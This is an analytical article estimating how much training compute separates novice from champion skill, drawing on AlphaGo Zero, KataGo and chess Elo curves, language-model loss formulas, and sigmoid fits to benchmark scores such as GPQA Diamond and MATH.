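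Sixty-four GPUs adjusted the network's parameters, but nearly all the compute went into playing the games, so it is better to count operations. A typical layer applies 256 filters, each covering 3 × 3 points, to 256 channels of data at all 361 points of the board. That takes 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 ≈ 2.1 × 10^8 multiplications and as many additions. The smaller network has 38 such layers and therefore uses about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP to evaluate one position. The program evaluated 1,600 positions per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, the smaller run used

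4.9 × 10^6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 positions × 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Adjusting the parameters adds less than 1%. The game length is an assumption, but it cancels out in the ratio between two points in the same run.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaZero to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Facebook's ELF OpenGo replicated the method in Go. David Wu reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that his KataGo then surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the compute.

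The table compares these runs. The estimates for ELF and KataGo assume GPUs running at 30% of a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the ImageGPT example above. The chess estimate assumes 100 moves per game, counting both sides. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master is a later version that won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Stockfish was a champion chess program.

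| Run | Blocks | Games | Hardware and time | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller | 20 | 4.9 million | 3 days | 2.5 × 10^22 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger | 40 | 29 million | 40 days | 3.1 × 10^23 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 20 | 21 million | 5,000 TPUs, 34 hours | 5 × 10^22 | Beat the smaller AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
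| AlphaZero, chess | 20 | 44 million | 5,000 TPUs, 9 hours | 1 × 10^22 | Beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 | – | 2,000 GPUs, 13–14 days | 9 × 10^22 | Beat top human players 20–0 |
| KataGo, 2019 | 6, growing to 20 | 4.2 million | Up to 28 GPUs, 19 days | 1.7 × 10^21 | Beat ELF in 239 games of 400 |

The ELF result against human players comes from *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). Later KataGo networks used far more compute than the 2019 run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts one major run at 6,730 GPU-days and a later network at 15,881 or more. On the same assumptions, these are about 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

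### Tying machine ratings to human ones

A program that plays only its own earlier versions can raise its rating by exploiting their mistakes. If each version scores 64% against the one before, ten versions add 1,000 points, but the program may improve much less against a human who doesn't make those mistakes. Silver and colleagues call this self-play bias and warn that it would make AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. To correct for it, they included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol when they calculated the ratings. They also held the ratings of several older programs at previously published values.

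The match against Lee Sedol shows how such an anchor works and how imprecise it is. AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, won four games to one. Taken alone, that score implies a lead of 400 × log10(4) ≈ 240 points, which puts Lee near 3,500. If Lee had won one more game, the implied lead would have been 70 points. The version that played Fan Hui won all five formal games, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate. The direct link between this scale and human professionals therefore consists of ten formal games.

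Ke Jie, then the strongest human player, was rated about 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). A blog post, *truth from zero* (2017), likewise puts AlphaGo Zero's final rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Professionals earn their ratings mostly against each other, so using 3,700 as champion level on DeepMind's scale assumes that the few matches between humans and programs were enough to put their ratings on the same scale.

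The alignment is weaker above the human range. Sixty wins in a row show with 95% confidence that AlphaGo Master was at least 500 points stronger than its opponents, but its rating of 4,858 is more than 1,100 points above Ke Jie's. The rest of that lead depends on games between programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses a similar chain of results to date superhuman play to 2017. A version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May, and a version published in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace argues that if the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version would have beaten him in more than half. This assumes that an advantage over one opponent carries over to another, which the attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* show is not always true.

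### The width on AlphaGo Zero's curve

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research read two points off the graph of the smaller run, a rating of about 2,400 at hour 15 and about 4,000 at hour 40. If the run used compute at a steady rate, it had used 40 / 15 ≈ 2.7 times as much by the second point as by the first, an increase of 0.43 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The rating rose by about 1,600 points over that interval, or about 3,750 points per OOM.

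The paper's text supports this reading. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. A straight line through the two points gives a rating of about 3,830 then, within 100 points of AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. Reading ratings off a graph can introduce larger errors. Google DeepMind's (2017) description of the larger run's graph puts AlphaGo Lee at approximately 3,500, about 240 points too low. Errors of 200 points in opposite directions at the two ends would put the slope anywhere from 2,800 to 4,700, which is still very steep.

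The top of this range is too high for a human champion. Ending it at Ke Jie's 3,700 reduces the width to 1,300 / 3,750 ≈ 0.35 OOMs, a factor of 2.2. The bottom is also too high for a novice, since Greenblatt estimates that a player rated 2,400 is around the thousandth best in the world. The 0.35 OOMs therefore cover only the gap between a very strong player and the strongest.

The paper's sample games roughly show where a beginner falls on the training curve. After 3 hours, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play showed a grasp of the fundamentals, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. If 3 hours corresponds to a beginner and 36 hours to a champion, training compute grew 12-fold in between, a width of 1.1 OOMs. The style of one game is weak evidence of playing strength, but the result isn't extremely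 sensitive to where the beginner is placed. Putting the beginner at 1 hour would raise the width to 1.6 OOMs.

AlphaZero provides a check on the compute estimate for champion-level play. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 of its 34 hours of Go training, and those 8 hours used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used the same amount in the 36 hours it took to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

The larger AlphaGo Zero run took longer than the smaller one to reach ratings of both 2,400 and 4,000, as Greenblatt notes. Its network needed twice as many FLOP per position, but it played fewer than half as many games per day, so the two runs used compute at nearly the same rate. The larger run therefore used more compute to reach each rating, which means the compute needed depends on the network.

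Combining the runs gives a much gentler slope. The smaller run reached AlphaGo Lee's level with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the larger one ended with a rating of 5,185 after 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1,450 points over 1.4 OOMs, or roughly 1,000 points per OOM. Even this slope is probably too steep, because the final rating comes from games with 5 seconds per move, while the training curve used 0.4 seconds.

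### Why the slope is steeper than in Hex

Greenblatt's readings imply a slope about seven times the 510 points per order of magnitude that Jones found in Hex. The difference could come from using a single training run instead of a family of networks, from more search during play, from inflated ratings or from the game itself.

KataGo helps separate these explanations. It plays the same game as AlphaGo Zero, and Wu tested it with the same 1,600 positions per move, but KataGo started with a small network and moved to larger ones during training. We can calculate its slope from the positions it recorded for training. For each recorded position, KataGo ran an average of one full search and three quick ones, which together used about 900 network evaluations in the first two days and 1,600 afterwards. Wu assumes that the compute per evaluation is proportional to the number of blocks times the square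 of the number of channels. The table gives the running total of compute as the equivalent number of evaluations by the largest network, in billions.

| Network (blocks × channels) | Day completed | Total compute | Elo relative to ELF | Wu's rough description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 0.87 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 4.5 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 62 | −329 | Superhuman |
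| 20 × 256 | 19 | 224 | +76 | Superhuman |

From the first network to the last, compute grew about 256-fold, or 2.4 OOMs, and the rating rose by 1,352 points. The slope is about 560 points per OOM, close to the figure for Hex. The compute totals are too high, since Wu counts only 2.5 billion evaluations at around two days, less than half of what this method gives, but an error by the same factor throughout the run would not change the slope. Measuring compute by GPU time instead gives about 860 points per OOM, probably because small networks use a large GPU inefficiently. Both slopes are far below 3,750 points per OOM, so neither the game nor the amount of search can explain most of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Hex.

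AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search support the same conclusion. After the larger run, the network alone, playing the move it considered most likely, had a rating of 3,055. With search it had 5,185. If search adds nothing to an untrained network and random play has a rating of zero, training added 5,185 points with search and 3,055 without, so search made the average slope about 1.7 times as steep. If random play has a rating below zero, which is likely, the ratio is even smaller. However, most of the 2,130-point difference could have arisen while the program was passing through the human range, in which case search would matter more there than the average suggests. Greenblatt suspects that it matters a lot. He estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill per OOM from AlphaGo Zero, but perhaps only about 1 without search.

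Without search, the width is undefined because the network was still about 650 points weaker than Ke Jie after 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training.

Inflated ratings are harder to rule out, because AlphaGo Zero's curve depends heavily on games between its own versions, while Wu rated KataGo largely against programs from other projects. But inflation alone can't explain the steepness. The beginner's position on the curve comes from style of play, not a rating, and AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol supports the champion's position. These positions are 1.1 OOMs apart, which at 560 points per OOM would be worth only about 600 points. The beginner would then be expected to score 3% against the world's best player, which is far too high.

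Another possible cause is a change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lowering it late in a run often produces a quick improvement, and Greenblatt warns that this can make progress look misleadingly fast. The lower rate probably didn't affect his two points. Silver and colleagues first lowered the rate after 400,000 of the smaller run's 700,000 steps. If the steps were evenly spaced, that was about hour 41, after the program had reached 4,000.

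The most likely explanation is therefore that Greenblatt's points come from one training run with a network of fixed size. A network large enough to play like a champion uses more compute than necessary to reach the level of a strong amateur, which makes the range look narrow. KataGo's results suggest how large this effect is. Its first network played at the level of a strong or top amateur, and champion level lies somewhere between its second and third, so the range from amateur to champion is between 0.7 and 1.9 OOMs wide. At KataGo's slope, the 1,300-point gap between the thousandth-best player and Ke Jie would take about 2.3 OOMs instead of 0.35. However, Wu's descriptions are only rough, and KataGo's algorithm differs from AlphaGo Zero's in several ways.

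### Chess engines and trained networks

Human ratings are better in chess than in Go, but they are harder to compare with the ratings of self-play programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the highest human rating, set by Magnus Carlsen, at 2,882 and AlphaZero's just below 3,500. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which was already much stronger than any human player, after 4 of its 9 hours of training. It must therefore have passed the human champion with less than about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

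Finding the compute at beginner level is harder. Silver and colleagues anchored the chess ratings to a published rating for Stockfish, not to matches between AlphaZero and people. A beginner is more than 2,500 points below that anchor, so any error in the chain of games between them would affect the width. Silver and colleagues also note that frequent draws at high levels compress chess ratings compared with those in shogi or Go. For example, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish without losing a game, but that equals a lead of only 100 points.

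The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played was a classical engine, the kind of program that dominated computer chess for decades. It scored positions using features that people had designed, such as piece values and king safety, and its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Its strength came from combining this evaluation with a very fast search. Some other programs combined search with learned evaluations. For example, Giraffe trained a neural network by self-play and reached roughly the level of an international master.

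The 30 to 60 points that Grace gives for each doubling of an engine's hardware come mostly from this search. The same engine plays better on a computer twice as fast, although its training compute hasn't changed. A developer trains an engine once for all its later games, but the engine has to search again on every move.

Even as a measure of search, 30 to 60 points per doubling applies to only one kind of chess program. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues found that it gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. In Go, AlphaGo Zero may have gained even more from search. At about 8,000 positions per second, half AlphaZero's speed in Go because its network was twice as deep, it could evaluate about 40,000 positions in 5 seconds. Going from one evaluation to 40,000 takes about 15 doublings, so the 2,130-point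 gain from search works out to roughly 140 points per doubling.

The engine figure doesn't explain the whole history of computer chess either. According to AI Impacts, engine ratings rose from about 800 in 1957 to above the human record in 2006. If hardware speed doubled every two years, those 49 years contained about 24 doublings, worth between 700 and 1,500 points. The remaining 600 to 1,400 points would have to come from better programs.

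## One training run or many models of different sizes

AlphaGo Zero's curve plots one network's performance against training compute as it trains, while Jones's frontier for Hex plots the best performance among many networks at each level of training compute. The two methods can give very different estimates of how much compute separates the same novice and champion levels.

A single-run curve plots checkpoints of one network of fixed size, so it shows how much longer that network has to train to get from novice to champion level. A model-family curve plots separately trained models, each the best size for its compute budget. It shows how much more compute a developer needs to build a champion-level model than to build a novice-level one.

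### The loss formula

Language models show the difference clearly because one formula covers both curves. These models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and the loss measures how badly they do it. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with

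L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The size term, A / N^a, is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the data term, B / D^b, is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss, L − E.

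Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with budget C who chooses a network of size N can afford D = C / (6N) tokens. The reducible loss is then

L − E = A × N^(−a) + B × (6N / C)^b

A larger network reduces the size term but increases the data term, because it leaves less compute for data. The best size is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

a × A × N^(−a−1) = b × B × (6 / C)^b × N^(b−1)

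N^(a+b) = (aA / bB) × (C / 6)^b

The best N therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)), and D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting these back makes both terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same best size and notes that if a and b are nearly equal, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as budgets grow.

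In a single run the model size N is fixed, so the size term is constant and only the data term shrinks, in proportion to C^(−b). Early in the run the data term is much larger than the size term, so the reducible loss falls at nearly this rate.

If a = b = 0.35, the exponent across best-size models is 0.35 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.175, so halving the reducible loss takes 0.301 / 0.175 ≈ 1.72 OOMs, or about 52 times as much compute. Within the data-limited run, it takes 0.301 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86 OOMs, or about 7 times as much. The data-limited run takes half as many OOMs because all of its additional compute goes into data. Across best-size models, a tenfold increase in compute increases the data only 3.2 times, because the network also grows 3.2 times larger.

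If a model's skill depends only on its loss, the same two losses mark the ends of the human range on both curves. The comparison then also applies to going from novice to champion, even though that is not the same as halving the reducible loss.

### Why a run flattens

Loss stops falling steeply during a run when the data term has shrunk to about as large as the size term, which stays constant. The table shows this for a = b = 0.35. C* is the compute budget for which the network is the best size, and loss is measured in units of the network's size term.

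| Compute | Reducible loss, single run | Reducible loss, best-size models |
|---|---|---|
| C* / 1,000 | 12.22 | 6.70 |
| C* / 100 | 6.01 | 4.48 |
| C* / 10 | 3.24 | 2.99 |
| C* | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 × C* | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| 100 × C* | 1.20 | 0.89 |

The single run's loss curve touches the model family's curve at C* and is higher everywhere else. Before C*, the run improves faster than the family because it starts with a much higher loss. After C*, it improves more slowly, and its reducible loss can never fall below 1.

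The width of a range therefore depends on where in the run it falls. Going from 12 to 6 takes 0.98 OOMs, and going from 6 to 3 takes 1.14. Going from 3 to 1.5 takes 1.72, the same as across best-size models. Going from 2.4 to 1.2 takes 2.4 OOMs, and going from 2 to 1 is impossible. A single run can make the human range look too narrow if the range comes early, too wide if it comes late, and infinitely wide if the network can't reach champion level.

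AlphaGo Zero's two runs fit the early case, since the larger network needed more compute than the smaller one to reach the same ratings. Redwood Research estimated human skill per order of magnitude of compute in Go from a single run because it had no figures comparing separate compute-optimal runs.

In practice, the performance of a fixed-size language model does level off with more training. In *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, on different amounts of text. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice language tests rose from about 46% with 20 billion tokens to 52% with 80 billion, but 160 billion tokens added less than one more point. A small model can still sometimes match a larger one. In *MiniCPM* (2024), a model with 36 million parameters matched one with 170 million, but used about 4 times the training compute (0.6 OOMs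 more).

### What the exponents are

Hoffmann and colleagues' values of a and b were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and the original team confirmed this. The original fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla. The new fit implies about 20 and puts a at 0.348 and b at 0.366, close to the 0.35 in the example.

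Two papers from August 2026 give lower values. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to an existing collection of training runs called Farseer and to a new set of runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to models with up to 983 million parameters. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

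| Fit | a | b | OOMs to halve reducible loss, best-size models | OOMs to halve it, data-limited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.281 | 0.253 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

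The number of OOMs varies between fits, partly because the models were trained on different text, but the ratio between the two columns, 1 + b/a, is between 1.8 and 2.1 in every row. The finding that a data-limited run makes a range look about half as wide is therefore more reliable than any of the widths.

Both 2026 papers argue that the formula itself needs a correction. It predicts the loss worst when size and data are far out of proportion, as they are very early or very late in a run at fixed size. They get better predictions from

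L = E + (A / N^a + B / D^b)^k

with k mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, although on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data Videau and colleagues found k close to 1, which gives back the simpler formula. Raising the bracket to a power doesn't change which N minimises it, so the derivation still works and both exponents are simply multiplied by k.

With the corrected formula, Ajroldi and colleagues get an exponent of 0.084 across best-size models, so halving the reducible loss would take 3.6 OOMs instead of 2.3. The two formulas disagree less than these figures suggest, because the corrected one also puts E at 1.03 instead of 1.42, which leaves more reducible loss to halve. For a fixed drop in total loss from 2.5 to 2.1, the simple formula gives 1.5 OOMs and the corrected one 1.6. Forecasters should therefore not compare halvings from fits with different values of E.

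### Checkpoints and the learning rate

The formula describes fully trained models, but most checkpoints are saved before training ends. This matters because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, during a run. A high rate makes the steps noisy, and lowering it lets the parameters settle. Developers either lower the rate gradually over the whole planned run, following a cosine curve, or keep it constant until near the end. In the *MiniCPM* experiments, which kept the rate constant until the last stage, the loss dropped sharply once the rate began to fall.

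A checkpoint taken before the learning rate has fallen performs worse than a finished model of the same size that used the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were noticeably worse when they set the cosine schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. They think this effect skewed the results of an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who used one schedule length for all models. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

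Hoffmann and colleagues also built a compute frontier from their training curves. They trained networks of many sizes with several schedule lengths, then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Every point they picked came from the last 15% of its run. So at each of these levels, a nearly finished model, often of a different size, had a lower loss than any model that was earlier in its run.

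Qi and colleagues measured the gap between models of equal size. They compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models whose complete training runs were 20 or 40 billion tokens long. Before the maths test, they briefly trained each model on worked problems, and they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Model | Language tests (%) | Maths, easiest level (%) | Maths, next level (%) |
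|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion tokens, finished | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

On the language tests, the checkpoints score 0.3 to 0.4 points below the finished models. Doubling the training of a finished model adds about 3 points, so the gap is equivalent to roughly an eighth of a doubling, or 0.04 OOMs. In maths, the checkpoints are 2.5 to 8.6 points behind, but this gap can't be clearly converted into compute because the finished models didn't improve consistently between 20 and 40 billion tokens. The later checkpoint also did worse than the earlier one, so some of the difference may be noise.

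These gaps leave out the effect of using a network that is too large for the compute spent so far, which the loss formula can estimate. With a = b = 0.35, a checkpoint at a tenth of C* has used 1.6 times as much compute as a smaller model of the best size would need to perform equally well. At a hundredth of C*, it has used 5.4 times as much. Early in a run, the wrong network size can therefore distort the curve far more than the learning rate does, which accounts for 0.04 OOMs on the language tests.

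The learning-rate penalty can make the human range look wider or narrower because it changes during a run. Ajroldi and colleagues found that lowering the rate helps larger models more, and that the gain tends to grow as training goes on. If the model reaches both novice and champion level before the rate drops, the penalty delays champion level more, and the range looks wider. If it reaches champion level only after the drop, the penalty delays only novice level, and the range looks narrower.

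Researchers disagree about how useful intermediate checkpoints are for fitting scaling laws. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends including them because fits that use them predict losses well. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that they only sometimes make the fits more stable. The width of the compute range from novice to champion depends on just two endpoints, so a bias in either one affects it directly, whereas a few biased points can have little effect on a fit that averages over many runs.

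Avoiding the problem takes fairly little compute. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that the best results from a cosine schedule were almost identical to those from a learning rate held constant and then lowered to zero over the last 20% of training. Researchers can therefore train one long run at a constant rate, save checkpoints along the way, and briefly continue training from each one while lowering the rate. Ajroldi and colleagues did this at eight points between 6 and 200 billion tokens, and estimate that it roughly halved the compute they needed. The resulting curve is free of the learning-rate distortion, but it still comes from a network of one size and still flattens.

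### Forecasting successive generations

A forecast about successive generations of models should use the model-family curve, which is built from finished models. For each new generation, developers usually choose a new size to suit a larger budget and train that model to the end, rather than continuing the last run. The single-run curve suits a narrower question, such as how soon a network already in training will go from novice to champion level.

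The model size that gives the lowest loss is not always the best size for a particular skill. Qi and colleagues compared two models trained with the same compute, one with 1 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, the other with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens. With a = b = 0.35 and a best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller model should have about 12% more reducible loss. Yet after both received the same further maths training, the smaller model solved 14.1% of the maths problems and the larger one 11.3%. A frontier for maths should therefore use maths scores, just as Jones's frontier for Hex uses ratings.

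Developers may also choose smaller networks than the formula recommends, because these take less compute to run. This barely affects the width if every generation uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. When a and b are equal, the loss is higher by the same factor at every budget, so the novice and champion levels both need more compute by the same factor. The width grows only if the ratio rises between generations. If the novice-level model used 20 tokens per parameter and the champion-level model used 320, the champion-level model would need about 0.28 OOMs more compute than if it also used 20.

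## How language model benchmark scores rise with training compute

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but most people can't judge a model's skill from a loss of, say, 2.1. Developers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems, and report the share that a model gets right. This share often follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute.

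### The formula

A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line for long because it has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling is 100%, or slightly less if the answer key contains mistakes. The curve between them bends because questions differ in difficulty. If a test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

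The usual formula is a sigmoid, the same curve that links rating leads to expected scores in the Elo system:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness per OOM. Let p be the share of the rise that a model has completed, so that p = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Solving for x gives

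x = m + ln(p / (1 − p)) / k

The logarithm is ln 9 ≈ 2.197 at p = 0.9 and −2.197 at p = 0.1. Going from 10% to 90% of the rise therefore takes

width = 2 × ln 9 / k ≈ 4.39 / k OOMs

The slope at any point is k × (ceiling − floor) × p × (1 − p). It is greatest at p = 0.5:

steepest slope = k × (ceiling − floor) / 4

The 10-to-90 width belongs to the test. The width of the human range also depends on where novices and experts score on it.

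### GPQA Diamond and MATH

Epoch AI compared models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with their estimated training compute. Most models trained with less than about 10^24 FLOP scored near chance, and some, such as Yi-1.5-34B at 6%, did worse because they failed to handle the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute.

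If a curve running from 25% to 100% has a maximum slope of 12 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, then k = 4 × 12 / 75 = 0.64, and the 10-to-90 width is 4.39 / 0.64 ≈ 6.9 OOMs. A developer would need about 7 million times as much compute to raise the score from 32.5% to 92.5%.

This calculation assumes that the trend was measured near the middle of the curve, at a score of 62.5%, but it was probably measured lower. The best model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's table, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 51%. If the slope is 12 points per OOM at a score of 40%, a fifth of the way up the curve, then k = 12 / (75 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 1.0 and the width is only 4.4 OOMs. The calculation also assumes that the ceiling is 100% and that the models differ only in compute.

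On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition maths problems, Epoch AI found a gain of about 17 points per OOM, with much more scatter. Guessing hardly helps, so the range is about 100 points. With the same assumption about the slope, k is 0.68 and the width is 6.5 OOMs. The two tests have similar widths, although one has a much steeper slope in points per OOM.

### How well compute predicts scores

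David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) tests whether the scores of larger models can be predicted from those of smaller ones. The study covered 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. It used BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Owen first estimated each model's loss from its size and training data. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best network size. This corrects for networks that are too large or too small for their compute budget. He fitted a sigmoid to the scores of all but the models with the most scaled compute, then checked its predictions against the scores of the models he had left out.

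Predictions made one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute ahead had an average error of 6 percentage points for whole benchmarks, equivalent to half an OOM on a curve that rises by 12 points per OOM. Predictions from weak models alone were poor because the bottom of the curve is nearly flat, which makes it hard to tell where the rise will begin. Single tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks.

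Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. A single underlying measure of capability explained nearly 80% of the variation across eight standard benchmarks, and three measures explained about 97%. Within each family, the main measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

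capability ≈ θ × log10(C) + ν

Scores on other tests then followed a sigmoid in these capabilities. Both θ and ν differ between families, but only θ affects the width of a range. A higher ν reduces the compute needed at both ends by the same factor, while a family with a higher θ crosses the range in fewer OOMs. Even for a single test, the width may therefore depend on how the model is built.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the scores of 30 larger models. Predictions from the capability measures were accurate, which supports the sigmoid. Predictions from raw FLOP were much worse, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute. Compute is therefore a weak predictor of scores when the models come from many developers.

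A developer planning a model may care more about the best score achievable with a given amount of compute than about the average score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. Pre-training is the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Most released models also go through post-training, in which developers tune them to follow instructions or solve problems. The estimates draw on about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. The paper uses the 98% level instead of the maximum because a single unusual model could determine the maximum.

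For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, they obtained:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition maths | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and measuring the share of models from the next period that fell below them. That share differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. This comparison understates the curves' advantage because nearly every low-compute model falls below the flat line, and a share of 100% instead of 98% counts as an error of only 2 points.

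The curves stayed stable on four of the six tests. The main exception was maths, where newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues also found that models without post-training were close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Pre-training compute therefore predicts knowledge scores better than maths scores, which depend heavily on post-training.

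Scores on some tasks don't follow a regular curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pre-training loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Developers often predict benchmark scores in two steps. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the probability that a larger model would assign to correct answers. It then related that probability to accuracy, using both these models and older ones trained with more compute. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses two steps, because the standard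 formulas for loss do not model task accuracy well.

### How the test shapes the curve

Scores on two tests of the same skill can rise over different ranges of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assigns each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope that describes how quickly it saturates. The slope depends partly on how much the questions vary in difficulty.

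For example, suppose a model's chance of answering a single question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over 2 OOMs of compute. If all the questions are equally hard, the whole test also has a width of 2 OOMs. If the midpoints for different questions have a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, the test's width is a little over 4 OOMs. Dropping the easiest and hardest questions could therefore halve the width without any change in the models.

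Guessing raises the floor and makes the slope smaller in points, but it doesn't change k, so the width comes out wrong only if the calculation ignores the floor. With a floor of zero, the 12 points per OOM on GPQA Diamond would imply a width of 9.2 OOMs instead of 6.9. Some models score below chance, and part of their early improvement comes from learning to answer in the right format. This makes the start of the curve steeper without any gain in scientific skill.

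Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. It raises the floor without changing k if every model has memorised the same share of the questions. If larger models have memorised more, the curve looks too steep and the range too narrow.

A single benchmark score can be very misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that one model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but mention leaked questions and overfitting to the benchmark as possible reasons for such outliers.

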